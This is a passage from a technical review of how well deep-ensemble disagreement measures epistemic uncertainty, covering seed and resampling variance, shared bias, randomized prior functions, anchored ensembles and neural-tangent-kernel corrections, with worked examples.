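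| Task | Slope of resampling term against seed term | Slope of ensemble estimate against seed term | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

If the fitted lines pass close to the origin, seed variation accounts for about 83% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on the other tasks. The deep ensemble ranks test examples much as the seed term does, but its estimates are smaller than the full bootstrap estimates because it leaves out the resampling term. Combining the slopes puts the ensemble's estimate at about 78% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only about 54% on ISIC.

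Seed variation may account for an even larger share, because averaging ten members doesn't remove it completely. A tenth of the seed variance remains in each ensemble's average prediction, and the calculation counts it as an effect of resampling. By the variance approximation, this adds about 0.1 to the first column, so the CIFAR-10 slope should be nearer 0.11. With four members, it adds around 0.25, which is half of the ImageNet slope.

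However, the split counts every effect that depends on both data and seed as seed variation. Suppose resampling changes the weights of some examples, and training from the same starting point then reaches a different solution. If the direction of this change differs from seed to seed, it averages out over seeds and is counted in the seed term, even though resampling caused it. Fixing the seed first and then resampling would count it as a data effect. The experiments therefore show that data effects common to all seeds are small, but they don't show that the data matter little overall.

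Short training may also have increased the seed variation. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 15 passes over the data and reached an average accuracy of only 83%.

Another experiment excluded seed variation by starting from a single network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Instead of retraining on resampled data, Jain and Bates predicted the effect of resampling with influence functions, which estimate how a network's weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more. The resulting mutual information was about a tenth of an estimate from dropout. They suspect the missing seed variation explains the gap, but the calculation also varied only the last two layers, which would lower the estimate too.

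### The theorem assumes that seeds make no difference

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the truth, that the parameters are identifiable (only one setting of them produces the truth), and that training reaches the best fit on each dataset with negligible error. Under these assumptions, every seed leads to essentially the same prediction, so the seed term makes up a vanishing share of the bootstrap estimate and the resampling term alone must account for the mutual information.

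In the logistic regression, for example, an ensemble of different seeds would report no epistemic uncertainty, although the bootstrap matches the posterior there.

This undermines the argument connecting deep ensembles to the posterior. The theorem justifies the bootstrap in models where the resampling term accounts for nearly all of the bootstrap uncertainty, but the experiments use networks where the seed term is larger. The theorem does not imply that the bootstrap estimate equals the Bayesian mutual information in those networks. Jain and Bates acknowledge that nobody would expect deep networks to be correctly specified and identifiable. They also call their experiments limited and ask for more comprehensive studies.

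The argument still fails if it allows for reordered hidden neurons, because reordering doesn't change the function and the seed term would still be zero. The term is positive because training with different seeds produces different functions, so the bootstrap has the same weighting problem as a plain ensemble.

The slopes also allow a rough check on whether seed variation follows the $1/N$ law. In a model that meets the theorem's assumptions, the uneven random weights make a resampled dataset equivalent to about half as many examples as the original. If seed variation followed the law, it would therefore be about half as large in the ensemble trained on the full data as in the others, but it was 83% to 94% as large. This is only weak evidence, since a big network may fit every example regardless of its weight, but it does not suggest that seed variation shrinks like posterior variance.

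Jain and Bates also acknowledge that a guarantee for unlimited data can seem meaningless for a quantity that is about having too little data. They respond with an active-learning experiment on MNIST, which began with 20 labelled images and added up to 300 more, each time choosing the image with the highest mutual information. A bootstrap of five networks, a deep ensemble of five and dropout performed similarly, and all did much better than random choice. This supports using any of the three to rank unlabelled examples when data are scarce. It provides little evidence about the scale of the estimates, because multiplying every score by ten would select the same images.

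### Variation that more members remove

Extra computation can average away seed variation, but not the effect of limited data. Suppose the robot's predicted movement has a seed variance of 0.020 and a data variance of 0.004. A single network's prediction then has a total variance of 0.024. Averaging ten networks cuts the seed part to 0.002, for a total of 0.006, and averaging a hundred brings the total to about 0.0042. But the disagreement among the networks, measured as the variance of their predictions, stays at about 0.020 however many there are.

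Jain and Bates showed the difference on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They trained ten-member ensembles on separate sets of 50,000 images and measured how much the averaged predictions changed from one set to another. The spread among ensembles trained on resampled versions of one set correlated well with this change (0.84) but was slightly too low. (Jiménez and colleagues also found that bootstrap ensembles understated the full variance.) The disagreement within a single ensemble was a worse guide and often much too high. Jain and Bates suggest bootstrapping whole ensembles to estimate how much the ensemble's average would change with new data.

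Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treated whole ensembles as the members of a larger ensemble, and the measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed. This is at least partly because averaging ten networks leaves only a tenth of a single network's seed variance, so ensembles disagree with one another far less than networks do. The amount of seed disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how much information is missing, because it depends on what one counts as a member even when the data are equally informative. Disagreement can still rank inputs by uncertainty if averaging shrinks it by a similar factor at every input.

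Seed variation can still reflect ignorance. The two kinds of function that fit the carpet data predict 1.0 and 2.0 metres on tile, and training ends at each half the time, so the average of many networks settles at 1.5. That average no longer varies with the seeds, but it is wrong by half a metre whichever prediction is true. Its squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance of the members' predictions, and only data from tile can reduce this error.

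Now suppose the true distance is 1.5 metres, and the members predict 1.0 and 2.0 because of random variation in training. Their disagreement is again 0.25, but their average is correct, and adding members is enough to solve the problem. An observer who sees only the predictions can't tell these cases apart.

The accuracies that Jain and Bates report suggest a mixture. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 89%, which removed about a third of the errors with no new data. Even ensembles trained on resampled data reached 88% on average, well above a single network trained on the full dataset. On ImageNet, averaging raised accuracy only from 55% to 59%, and on AG News accuracy stayed at 94%.

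Whether removable variation counts as epistemic depends partly on the definition. Jiménez and colleagues include anything that more data, a better model or a different learning algorithm can reduce, which covers seed variation. They define seed variation as present even with infinite data, but in their simulations it shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples. This suggests that seeds matter partly because the training data don't fully determine the model.

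In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive uncertainty measures by splitting an expected loss into bias, variance and entropy, and they identify the variance with epistemic uncertainty. The variance includes whatever the modeller chooses to treat as random, such as the training data or the seed. On this view, seed variation counts as epistemic uncertainty for someone who deploys one network with an arbitrary seed.

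If someone deploys the average of a very large ensemble as a single model, the seed is no longer random, and the entropy term includes the members' disagreement. When half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is 0.5 and all of its entropy counts as aleatoric, even though the members still disagree. The average's bias also remains, and computing it requires the true distribution.

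When the seed term dominates, Jain and Bates advise training a larger ensemble rather than collecting more data. That is good advice if the aim is a prediction that doesn't depend on the seeds. But for the robot that may move either 1.0 or 2.0 metres on tile, the larger ensemble's prediction would be stable and still half a metre off.

Finding out which term dominates also requires training many networks. Jain and Bates used 110 for their CIFAR-10 analysis, and they list the computation needed for retraining among their method's limitations. Checking whether adding ensemble members still lowers the error on held-out data takes less computation, but it works only for inputs like those already collected, and the robot has no data from tile.

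## The case that disagreement reflects the training procedure

The members of a plain deep ensemble train on the same data, so they can differ only through the random choices of training. Jain and Bates count the resulting disagreement as the larger part of epistemic uncertainty. On a harsher reading of the same fact, disagreement reflects the training procedure and carries little information about the world. If that is right, the members can agree where all of them are badly wrong, and an engineer can change their disagreement a hundredfold with a setting unrelated to the data.

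### An error that all members share

Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias matters as much to epistemic uncertainty as variance does, and that no measure based on spread can include it. In the one-dimensional problem on which their ensemble confused the two kinds of uncertainty, the inputs $x$ lie between 0 and 1 and the outcomes follow

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,x^4).$$

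Below $x=0.4$ the sine goes through more than seven full cycles and there is almost no noise. At $x=0.1$, for example, the noise variance is 0.0001. Above 0.4 the curve falls smoothly, but the noise variance climbs to 1. A good estimator would therefore place most of the epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and most of the aleatoric uncertainty above it.

The ensemble's members smooth over the oscillations on the left. Jiménez and colleagues blame regularization, which covers anything that keeps a network from following its training data too closely, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights. All members have the same regularization, so they smooth in much the same way. If $f(x)$ is the true mean and $\hat f(x)$ the predicted one, the variance that a member learns is on average

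$$\mathbb E[\hat\sigma^2(x)]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose every member predicts zero throughout the oscillations. The square of a sine averages one half, so each member learns a variance of about 0.5, although the noise variance is about 0.0001. The members agree, so the epistemic term is zero. The total of 0.5 is correct because it matches the mean squared error of the predictions. But all of it is labeled "aleatoric", and someone who trusts the label will conclude that more data can't help.

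This affects which data a researcher collects. Suppose the robot's carpet has a seam that always jolts it at the same spot, and all five members smooth the jolt out of their predictions. A planner that adds the two variances still gets a high total at the seam, but a researcher who sends the robot only where the members disagree will never send it back there, even though a few more crossings might be enough for the model to learn the jolt.

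A calibration check won't reveal the problem, because it compares outcomes with the total uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues advise assessing bias separately, through held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out errors alone aren't sufficient, since squared error on new data contains both the noise and the squared bias. Repeating the same action from the same state would separate them, because if the robot jolts by the same amount every time, the jolt isn't noise.

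Regularization probably doesn't fully explain the failure on the left. The inputs cluster towards 1, and only about three of the 100 training points fall below $x=0.1$, where the sine goes through about six cycles. No method could recover six cycles from three points without being given the formula. Less regularized networks would also miss the oscillations, but they might miss them in different ways, and then the ensemble would at least show some disagreement.

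### How much of the variance an ensemble finds

Bias aside, an ensemble might still estimate the variance correctly. To test this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets from the formula and trained 10 networks on each, using different seeds. They used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference because it includes both data and procedural uncertainty.

With 100 training points, the reference variance averaged 0.041 over the test inputs, compared with 0.007 for a ten-member deep ensemble and 0.006 for a bootstrap ensemble, so resampling did not help. With 500 points, the reference variance was 0.013, the deep ensemble's was 0.004 and the bootstrap ensemble's was 0.003. The deep ensemble's average bias with 100 points was 0.147, or 0.022 when squared to match the scale of the variance. The error its members shared was therefore about three times the variance between them.

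Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture only procedural uncertainty, and these numbers fit that conclusion loosely. They also found that the procedural part of the reference exceeded the data part at almost all inputs. If that holds for the averages too, at least 0.02 of the 0.041 is procedural, and the ensemble captured only about a third of that 0.02. A difference in training length could be responsible, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes over the data and the ensembles for between 50 and 500. That would hardly defend ensembles, because disagreement would then depend on when training stops.

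Their second test gives clearer evidence. It uses records of New York taxi trips, and the networks predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Jiménez and colleagues could not draw new datasets, so they split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The ensembles also trained on about 12,000 trips.

| Average variance on the taxi data | |
|---|---|
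| Reference, total | 0.0129 |
| Reference, procedural part | 0.0096 |
| Reference, data part | 0.0033 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.0082 |

Here the deep ensemble captured most of the procedural part and about 64% of the total. The part it missed is real but smaller, and may be smaller still. An average over five seeds retains a fifth of the seed variance, so unless Jiménez and colleagues corrected for this, more than half of the 0.0033 is also seed variation.

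The ensemble's noise estimate also seems to have included little bias on this dataset. Its average noise variance was 0.1222, which differs by 0.0004 from the estimate of networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. That comparison can't reveal a bias that those networks share, but it suggests that the one-dimensional problem, which has the fewest data where the function is hardest to learn, is close to a worst case. For inputs that resemble the training data, the taxi result supports a moderate version of the criticism, in which disagreement is too low by about a third.

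### Subtracting the seed

If disagreement is a product of the training procedure, it should be possible to remove it without learning anything new about the world. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, laid the ground for this by splitting the error of a single network. Let $\hat h$ be its prediction, $\bar h_n$ the average prediction over all seeds on the same $n$ examples, $h_\infty$ the prediction that this average approaches with unlimited data, and $h^*$ the best possible prediction. Then

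$$\hat h-h^*=\underbrace{(\hat h-\bar h_n)}_{\text{procedural variability}}+\underbrace{(\bar h_n-h_\infty)}_{\text{data variability}}+\underbrace{(h_\infty-h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

A deep ensemble's spread estimates only the procedural variance, which comes from randomness in training, and leaves out the data variance, which comes from the choice of training examples. In simulations by Huang and colleagues with 32 input variables, going from 200 to 1,000 examples cut the estimated data variance from 0.0017 to 0.0004, while the procedural variance only fell from 0.0035 to 0.0033. They have since called this version of their paper a preliminary draft because it assumed, among other things, that the procedural and data parts are uncorrelated.

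Their later paper, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, drops those assumptions and works with very wide networks, whose behaviour in training is simple enough to write down. Let $s$ be the function that a network computes before training, $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their labels. After training, the prediction at $x$ is

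$$\hat h(x)=A(x)\,y+\big[s(x)-A(x)\,s(X)\big],$$

where $A(x)$ is a row of weights that depends on the inputs and the architecture, but not on the seed or the labels. The bracket is what remains of the starting function after training, and it is the only part that differs between members.

Two networks with the same starting weights and the same training inputs are enough to isolate the bracket. The first is trained as usual, and the second is trained with every label set to zero. The term $A(x)\,y$ vanishes for the second network, so its prediction is the bracket alone. Subtracting that from the first network's prediction leaves $A(x)\,y$, which is the average that an infinitely large ensemble would give if the starting functions average zero.

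In simulations with 16 input variables and 1,024 examples, the correction reduced a single network's mean squared error from 0.00316 to 0.00074, so more than three quarters of the original error came from the starting weights. If averaging $m$ networks reduces the error from starting weights to $1/m$ of its size, ensembles of two and five should have total errors of 0.00195 and 0.00123, close to the 0.00191 and 0.00120 that Huang and colleagues measured.

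The same subtraction shows how each part changes with more data. When the training set grew eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 examples, the error of the corrected network also fell by a factor of eight, but the part due to the starting weights fell by only a fifth. With two input variables, the part due to the starting weights fell by about 80%, presumably because a thousand points leave the starting function much less influence in two dimensions than in sixteen. This may be why Jiménez and colleagues, working in one dimension, saw seed variation shrink.

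Once the seed's contribution is removed, resampling can measure the data's contribution alone. Huang and colleagues split the data into batches, computed a corrected prediction from each and built a confidence interval from the spread between batches. With 16 variables and 1,024 examples, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 of 100 trials. Intervals based on dropout were about twice as wide but contained it in only 87. So a reliable interval for a prediction needn't use ensemble disagreement, which this approach eliminates before the measurement starts.

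The formula also implies that disagreement in a very wide network doesn't depend on the labels. If two ensembles were trained on the same inputs, one with smooth outcomes and the other with erratic ones, the members of each would disagree by the same amount. Any objection to ensembles on this ground would also apply to a Gaussian process with fixed settings, a standard Bayesian model of functions, because its posterior variance depends only on where the inputs are.

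A more serious objection to discarding disagreement is that the intervals were tested at the centre of the data. They are intervals for $h_\infty$, which can reasonably be taken as the truth only where unlimited data would reveal the truth. Unlimited carpet data would not reveal the truth about the robot on tile. The corrected network would still give a single prediction for tile, with no sign that no tile data supports it, whereas the members' leftover starting functions would at least differ there.

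### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot reduce

A June 2026 preprint by Young gives a precise example of this situation, restated here in terms of the robot. The tile is either slippery or rough, with equal prior probability, and which one it is remains hidden. On carpet, the robot drifts left or right with probability 0.5 each, whatever the tile is like. On tile, it drifts left with probability 0.9 if the tile is slippery and 0.1 if it is rough. All training data come from carpet, and the task is to predict what the robot will do on tile.

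Carpet trials carry no information about the hidden property, so the two possibilities are still equally likely after a million of them. The best prediction for tile is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.368 nats is epistemic uncertainty that no amount of carpet data can reduce, the same as for the two members that predicted 0.9 and 0.1.

Trials on tile reduce the uncertainty quickly. Young proves that at most $0.6^k$ nats remain after $k$ trials, or about 0.006 after ten. He therefore proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that only a different source of data can remove. A single epistemic score can't distinguish the two, so it isn't enough to decide which kind of data to collect.

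Collecting more data on one surface can raise the correct epistemic uncertainty about another. Suppose two hypotheses agree about the robot's behaviour on carpet but differ in how strongly its behaviour on tile follows its behaviour on carpet. More carpet data sharpen each hypothesis's prediction for tile, so the two differing predictions overlap less. In a Gaussian-process version of this example, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 points. An estimator whose output always falls as data arrive would therefore be wrong in this problem.

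None of this counts against ensembles yet. In a perfect ensemble for the tile question, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, giving a mutual information of 0.368. The case against ensembles depends on whether training produces such members.

### Collapse in networks trained across many datasets

Young proves that under one kind of training, disagreement does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a network learns from many separate tasks. Each task has a newly drawn hidden property and a record of a robot's trials on carpet, and the network has to predict whether the robot will drift left in one trial on tile. Across all tasks, the robot drifts left on tile half the time, whatever the carpet record looks like. A prediction of 0.5 therefore uniquely minimizes expected log loss. If training works, every ensemble member predicts 0.5 regardless of its seed. The members' disagreement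 goes to zero, but the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 because it is a property of the problem.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, each given twelve random bits as its carpet record. After 10 training steps the ensemble's mutual information averaged 0.231 nats, which reflects little more than the random starting weights. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035, about a thousandth of the true value, so better training had made the estimate worse.

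As in the one-dimensional problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the total uncertainty is correct but is divided wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic. A prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because half of the outcomes go each way. The members agree on this prediction, so nearly all of the 0.693 nats counts as aleatoric, even though a few trials on tile would remove more than half of it.

However, the theorem does not apply to an ordinary deep ensemble. Young states its scope as predictors trained across many datasets, and it requires the training objective to have a single best predictor, including at the query. The networks in the experiment were trained on millions of outcomes on tile from other tasks, which pushed every member towards 0.5. If a robot's ensemble is trained only on that robot's carpet data, its loss does not depend on what it predicts for tile, so its members can differ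 there.

Some dynamics models are closer to the theorem's setting. One example is an ensemble whose members are trained on logs from hundreds of robots and predict a new robot's behavior from its recent history. When that history doesn't cover a surface, the members could all have learned to predict the average over the earlier robots. They might then agree closely despite having very little information about the new robot, and the theorem gives a good reason not to treat that agreement as evidence of low epistemic uncertainty.

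### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Young analyses an ensemble trained on one dataset, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. The prediction is linear, $f_w(x)=x^\top w$, with more weights than data points, so many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Each member starts from weights $w_0$ drawn from $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2 I)$, where $\alpha$ is the initialization scale, and follows the gradient of the squared error until it fits the noiseless labels.

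With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the gradient is $X^\top(Xw-y)$. This is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can move the weights only in directions that the inputs span. Split $w_0$ into a part inside that span and a part perpendicular to it. Training replaces the inside part with whatever fits the labels, which is the same for every member. The perpendicular part never moves. If $P$ is the projection onto the perpendicular directions, the final weights are

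$$w_\infty=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y+Pw_0.$$

At a query $x_\star$, the members therefore differ only by $x_\star^\top Pw_0$. Since $w_0$ has variance $\alpha^2$ in every direction, the variance of the members' predictions is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert Px_\star\rVert^2,$$

the squared initialization scale times the squared length of the part of the query that lies outside the data's span.

Suppose the true weights have the prior $\mathcal N(0,\tau^2I)$. The data determine the inside part of the weights exactly but contain no information about the perpendicular part, which keeps its prior variance. The correct epistemic variance at the query is therefore $\tau^2\lVert Px_\star\rVert^2$, and the ensemble's estimate is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value.

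A single data point at $(1,0)$ determines the first weight, but a query at $(0,1)$ depends only on the second, which training never changes. With an initialization scale of 0.1 and a prior scale of 1, the ensemble's variance at the query is 0.01, while the true epistemic variance is 1. An initialization scale of 3 would raise the ensemble's variance to 9 with no change in the data. Because the ensemble's variance can exceed the true variance, it is unsafe to follow Jiménez and colleagues' recommendation to treat ensemble estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty.

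Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 members on a problem with 60 weights and 20 data points, at eleven initialization scales between about 0.03 and 10. The median relative error was 1.9%, about what sampling error alone would produce if he averaged the ten repeats first. The ensemble's variance matched the true variance only where the two scales were equal.

Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks optimization, and that epistemic uncertainty does not appear in its formula, is too strong for the linear model. The two variances differ only by a constant factor, and they share the factor $\lVert Px_\star\rVert^2$, which contains everything about the data and the query. Under either formula, a query at $(0,2)$ has four times the variance of one at $(0,1)$, and a query at $(2,0)$ has zero variance. The ensemble therefore ranks every input correctly, and its disagreement grows only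 in directions where data are missing. Only the scale is wrong, and setting $\alpha=\tau$ corrects it. Adding a random prior function to each member is based on a similar idea.

But the correct ranking depends on two simplifications. One is that the prior has the same scale in every direction, as the initialization does. If we add a third weight whose prior variance is only 0.01 and move the data point to $(1,0,0)$, the ensemble's variance is 0.01 at $(0,1,0)$ and 0.04 at $(0,0,2)$. The true variances are 1 and 0.04, so the ensemble ranks the two points in the wrong order. A neural network's starting weights are usually chosen to make training stable, and there is no particular reason for them to match anyone's beliefs about the function.

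The other simplification is that the labels have no noise. In the two-weight example, if the label at $(1,0)$ has a noise variance of 0.04, the true epistemic variance there is about 0.038, because one noisy label doesn't determine the first weight exactly. Every member still fits that label exactly, so their disagreement at $(1,0)$ is zero. At $(0,0.1)$ the ensemble's variance is 0.0001 and the true variance is 0.01. The ensemble's variance is therefore higher at the second query, although the first has nearly four times the epistemic variance. At $(1,0)$, the ensemble misses the data uncertainty that Jiménez and colleagues found missing from their ensembles, and no choice of $\alpha$ restores it.

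Practical ensembles stop training early and use tuned starting weights, so Young places them somewhere between collapse and pure initialization noise, but doesn't prove where. Their position may depend on the query, as it does in the linear model. There, training erases the differences between members inside the span of the data, while the starting weights determine how much they disagree outside it.

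## The case for adding a random prior to each member

The starting weights of a plain ensemble act as an accidental prior, because they affect how much the members differ where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed giving each member a deliberate prior instead. This prior is a second network with fixed random weights, and the member has to correct for it wherever it has data.

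Bootstrap resampling alone may not make ensemble members disagree where there is no data. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent has received only zero rewards so far. Every bootstrap sample of its experience contains only zero rewards, so every member can learn to predict zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited. Adding members or resamples doesn't change this. Different random seeds help only if training preserves enough of each member's initial function.

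Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The target is 5 at the right-hand end and zero at the other ten points. Small networks that differed only by seed barely disagreed anywhere, even outside the range of the data. Bootstrapped networks disagreed widely on the right, presumably because many resamples leave out the only nonzero point. They still agreed on the far left, where the nearest targets are all zero.

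### How the method works

For each member $k$, the procedure is:

1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and leave it untrained. This is the prior function.
2. Perturb the training data, either by adding random noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Start a second network $f_k$ from its own random weights.
4. Train only $f_k$, so that the sum $f_k(x)+\beta p_k(x)$ fits the perturbed data. The number $\beta$ is the prior scale.
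5. Use the whole sum, including the untrained part, to make predictions.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the robot moves 1.0 metre on carpet. If one member's prior function outputs 0.5 there, its trainable network learns to add 0.5. If another's outputs −0.2, its trainable network learns to add 1.2. Both members then predict 1.0 metre on carpet. Suppose that on tile, which neither member was trained on, the prior functions output 0.9 and −0.4 while the trainable networks still add 0.5 and 1.2. The members then disagree, predicting 1.4 and 0.8 metres.

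### An exact result for linear models

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure samples the posterior exactly. Let the targets be $y_i=x_i^\top w$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the weights have the prior $\mathcal N(0,\lambda I)$. Draw $\tilde w$ from this prior, add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each target to get $\tilde y_i$, and find the $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-x_i^\top(\tilde w+v)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

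The sum $\tilde w+v$ is then a draw from the posterior. Here $\tilde w$ corresponds to the prior function and $v$ to the trainable network.

Suppose there is one weight with prior variance 1, and four observations at input 1 with noise variance 1. The prior and each observation contribute a precision of 1, so the posterior variance is $1/5=0.2$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\tilde w+v=\frac{\tilde w+\tilde y_1+\tilde y_2+\tilde y_3+\tilde y_4}{5}.$$

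With the data held fixed, the prior draw and the four perturbed targets each have variance 1. The variance across members is therefore $(1+4)/25=0.2$, which matches the posterior variance.

Switching off one source of randomness at a time helps show what each one does. The table also includes a second weight with the same prior. This weight matters only on tile, so the carpet data do not affect it.

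| What differs between members | Variance of the carpet weight | Variance of the tile weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prior draw and perturbed targets | 0.20 | 1 |
| Prior draw only | 0.04 | 1 |
| Perturbed targets only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Nothing but the seed | 0 | 0 |
| *True posterior* | *0.20* | *1* |

Perturbing the targets supplies most of the variance where there are data but none where there are no data, which is the simplest argument against relying on the bootstrap. The random prior alone gives the right variance for tile, where there are no data, but only a fifth of the right variance for carpet, and that share shrinks quickly as data arrive. With 99 observations, the prior draw would contribute 0.0001 to the variance of the carpet weight, and the perturbed targets would contribute 0.0099.

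The seed contributes nothing because the penalty on $v$ gives the loss a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. The algorithm Osband and colleagues published for deep networks has no such penalty. Without it, each member's carpet weight would be the average of its four perturbed targets, with a variance of 0.25, and the prior draw would cancel out. The tile weight would be the prior draw plus the trainable part's starting value. These differences are small if the starting values are small, but the deep version isn't quite the procedure the lemma describes.

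### Exploration as a test

Osband and colleagues tested the method on networks that estimate the total reward that should follow each action. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one ensemble member at random and takes the actions that this member rates highest until the episode ends. A member that overrates an unvisited state will lead the agent there, even if the route takes many steps, and the visit then provides the data to correct the estimate.

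The main task takes place on an $N\times N$ grid, and the experimenter can increase $N$ to require deeper exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each step to the right reduces the return by $0.01/N$, and the only reward, worth 1, is at the far right. Going right every time therefore returns 0.99, and every other policy returns zero or less. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. An agent that explores by moving randomly needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward. At $N = 19$, this exceeds the experiment's limit of 500,000 episodes.

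The experiment used depths from 5 to 60, ensembles of 20 and five seeds. Bootstrapping alone clearly beat random moves, but only the ensemble with additive priors kept solving the task as the depth grew. Its learning time rose roughly with the cube of $N$. An agent that received a bonus for rarely visited states did much worse, even though it had the exact visit counts.

The result was similar on a harder control task, in which the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it in the centre, and was penalised for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with priors ever received a positive reward. The prior also had a large effect on exploration in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has hundreds of steps between rewards, although that comparison used three seeds.

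These results support the claim that ensemble members trained with different seeds and resampled data can still agree about states absent from their training data. They are weaker evidence that the disagreement added by random priors is the right size, because exploring the grid only requires some member to overestimate the value of the next unvisited cell.

### Anchoring the weights instead

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, put the randomness into the weights. Each member of their anchored ensemble has a penalty that pulls its weights towards its own draw from the prior, called an anchor. In a linear model with perturbed targets, this is equivalent to adding a prior function. Pearce and colleagues leave the targets unperturbed, however, and show that the weights then have covariance

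$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{post}}$$

instead of $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$, if the prior and the likelihood are Gaussian in the weights. For the carpet weight, this is $0.2\times1\times0.2=0.04$, the second row of the table. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would fix the problem. With an anchor variance of 5 instead of 1, the result is $5/25=0.2$. But the right width depends on how strongly the data constrain each weight, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

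Pearce and colleagues identify two cases in which the simple version is still exact. The first is a weight that has no effect on the training data but affects predictions elsewhere, like the tile weight. The second is a group of weights that can compensate for each other perfectly, so that the data determine only their combined effect. They argue that networks contain many weights of both kinds, and that wider networks contain more. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the ensemble's predictions moved closer to those of an exact Gaussian process as the networks got wider and the ensemble got larger, though a small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

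One image experiment compared five-member ensembles trained on pictures of clothing by how often each was at least 90% confident about other kinds of image. On photographs of animals and vehicles, a plain ensemble was that confident 30% of the time, an ensemble with ordinary regularization towards zero 12%, and an anchored ensemble 7%. On two types of clothing left out of training, the figures were 58%, 43% and 45%, in the same order. Anchoring therefore reduced high-confidence predictions more than ordinary regularization did on images very different from the training data, but not on unfamiliar clothes.

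The regression results also depend on the baseline. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, anchoring improved the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) from a deep ensemble's 1.38 to 0.96. But a single regularized network with one constant variance for all inputs scored 0.57. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about the benchmark, since a constant variance does not indicate which inputs are uncertain.

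### Wide networks need a different prior

Neither remedy makes a deep network's members exact posterior samples. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives the clearest account of why, using the limit of very wide networks. In this limit, the covariance function $K$ describes the random functions that networks compute before training, and a second covariance function, $\Theta$, determines how a correction at one input changes predictions at other inputs during training. In a Bayesian model of functions, the two would have to be proportional, because the prior determines how one observation should change the other predictions. They differ in a wide network because randomness in the last layer accounts for $K$, while $\Theta$ also includes the effect of training the earlier layers.

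Consider one noiseless training point and one query. Let $\Theta$ give each a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and let $K$ give each a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Training carries half of any correction over to the query, since $1/2=0.5$. The members of a plain ensemble then have a variance at the query of

$$1-2(0.5)(0.8)+0.5^2(1)=0.45.$$

The posterior variance is $2-1^2/2=1.5$ if $\Theta$ is the prior covariance and $1-0.8^2=0.36$ if $K$ is. The ensemble's disagreement is therefore less than a third of the posterior variance under the first prior and slightly more than the posterior variance under the second. He et al. prove that the disagreement lies between these two posterior variances for all wide networks trained with squared error.

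They correct the mismatch by adding an untrained random function to each member, chosen to supply the randomness missing from the earlier layers:

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the member's starting weights, and $\theta^*$ is a fresh random draw of the weights with the last layer set to zero. The starting function plus $\delta$ has covariance $\Theta$, so each trained member becomes an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit. To model noise in the targets, we must still perturb the targets and add a penalty, as in the linear lemma.

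On a one-dimensional problem with networks 512 units wide, only the corrected ensemble matched the exact posterior. To predict flight delays, He and colleagues trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested them on later ones. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights just after the training period, but better on those later in the year. The correction greatly reduced confident errors when networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on images of letters. It made no clear difference when CIFAR-10 classifiers were tested on SVHN.

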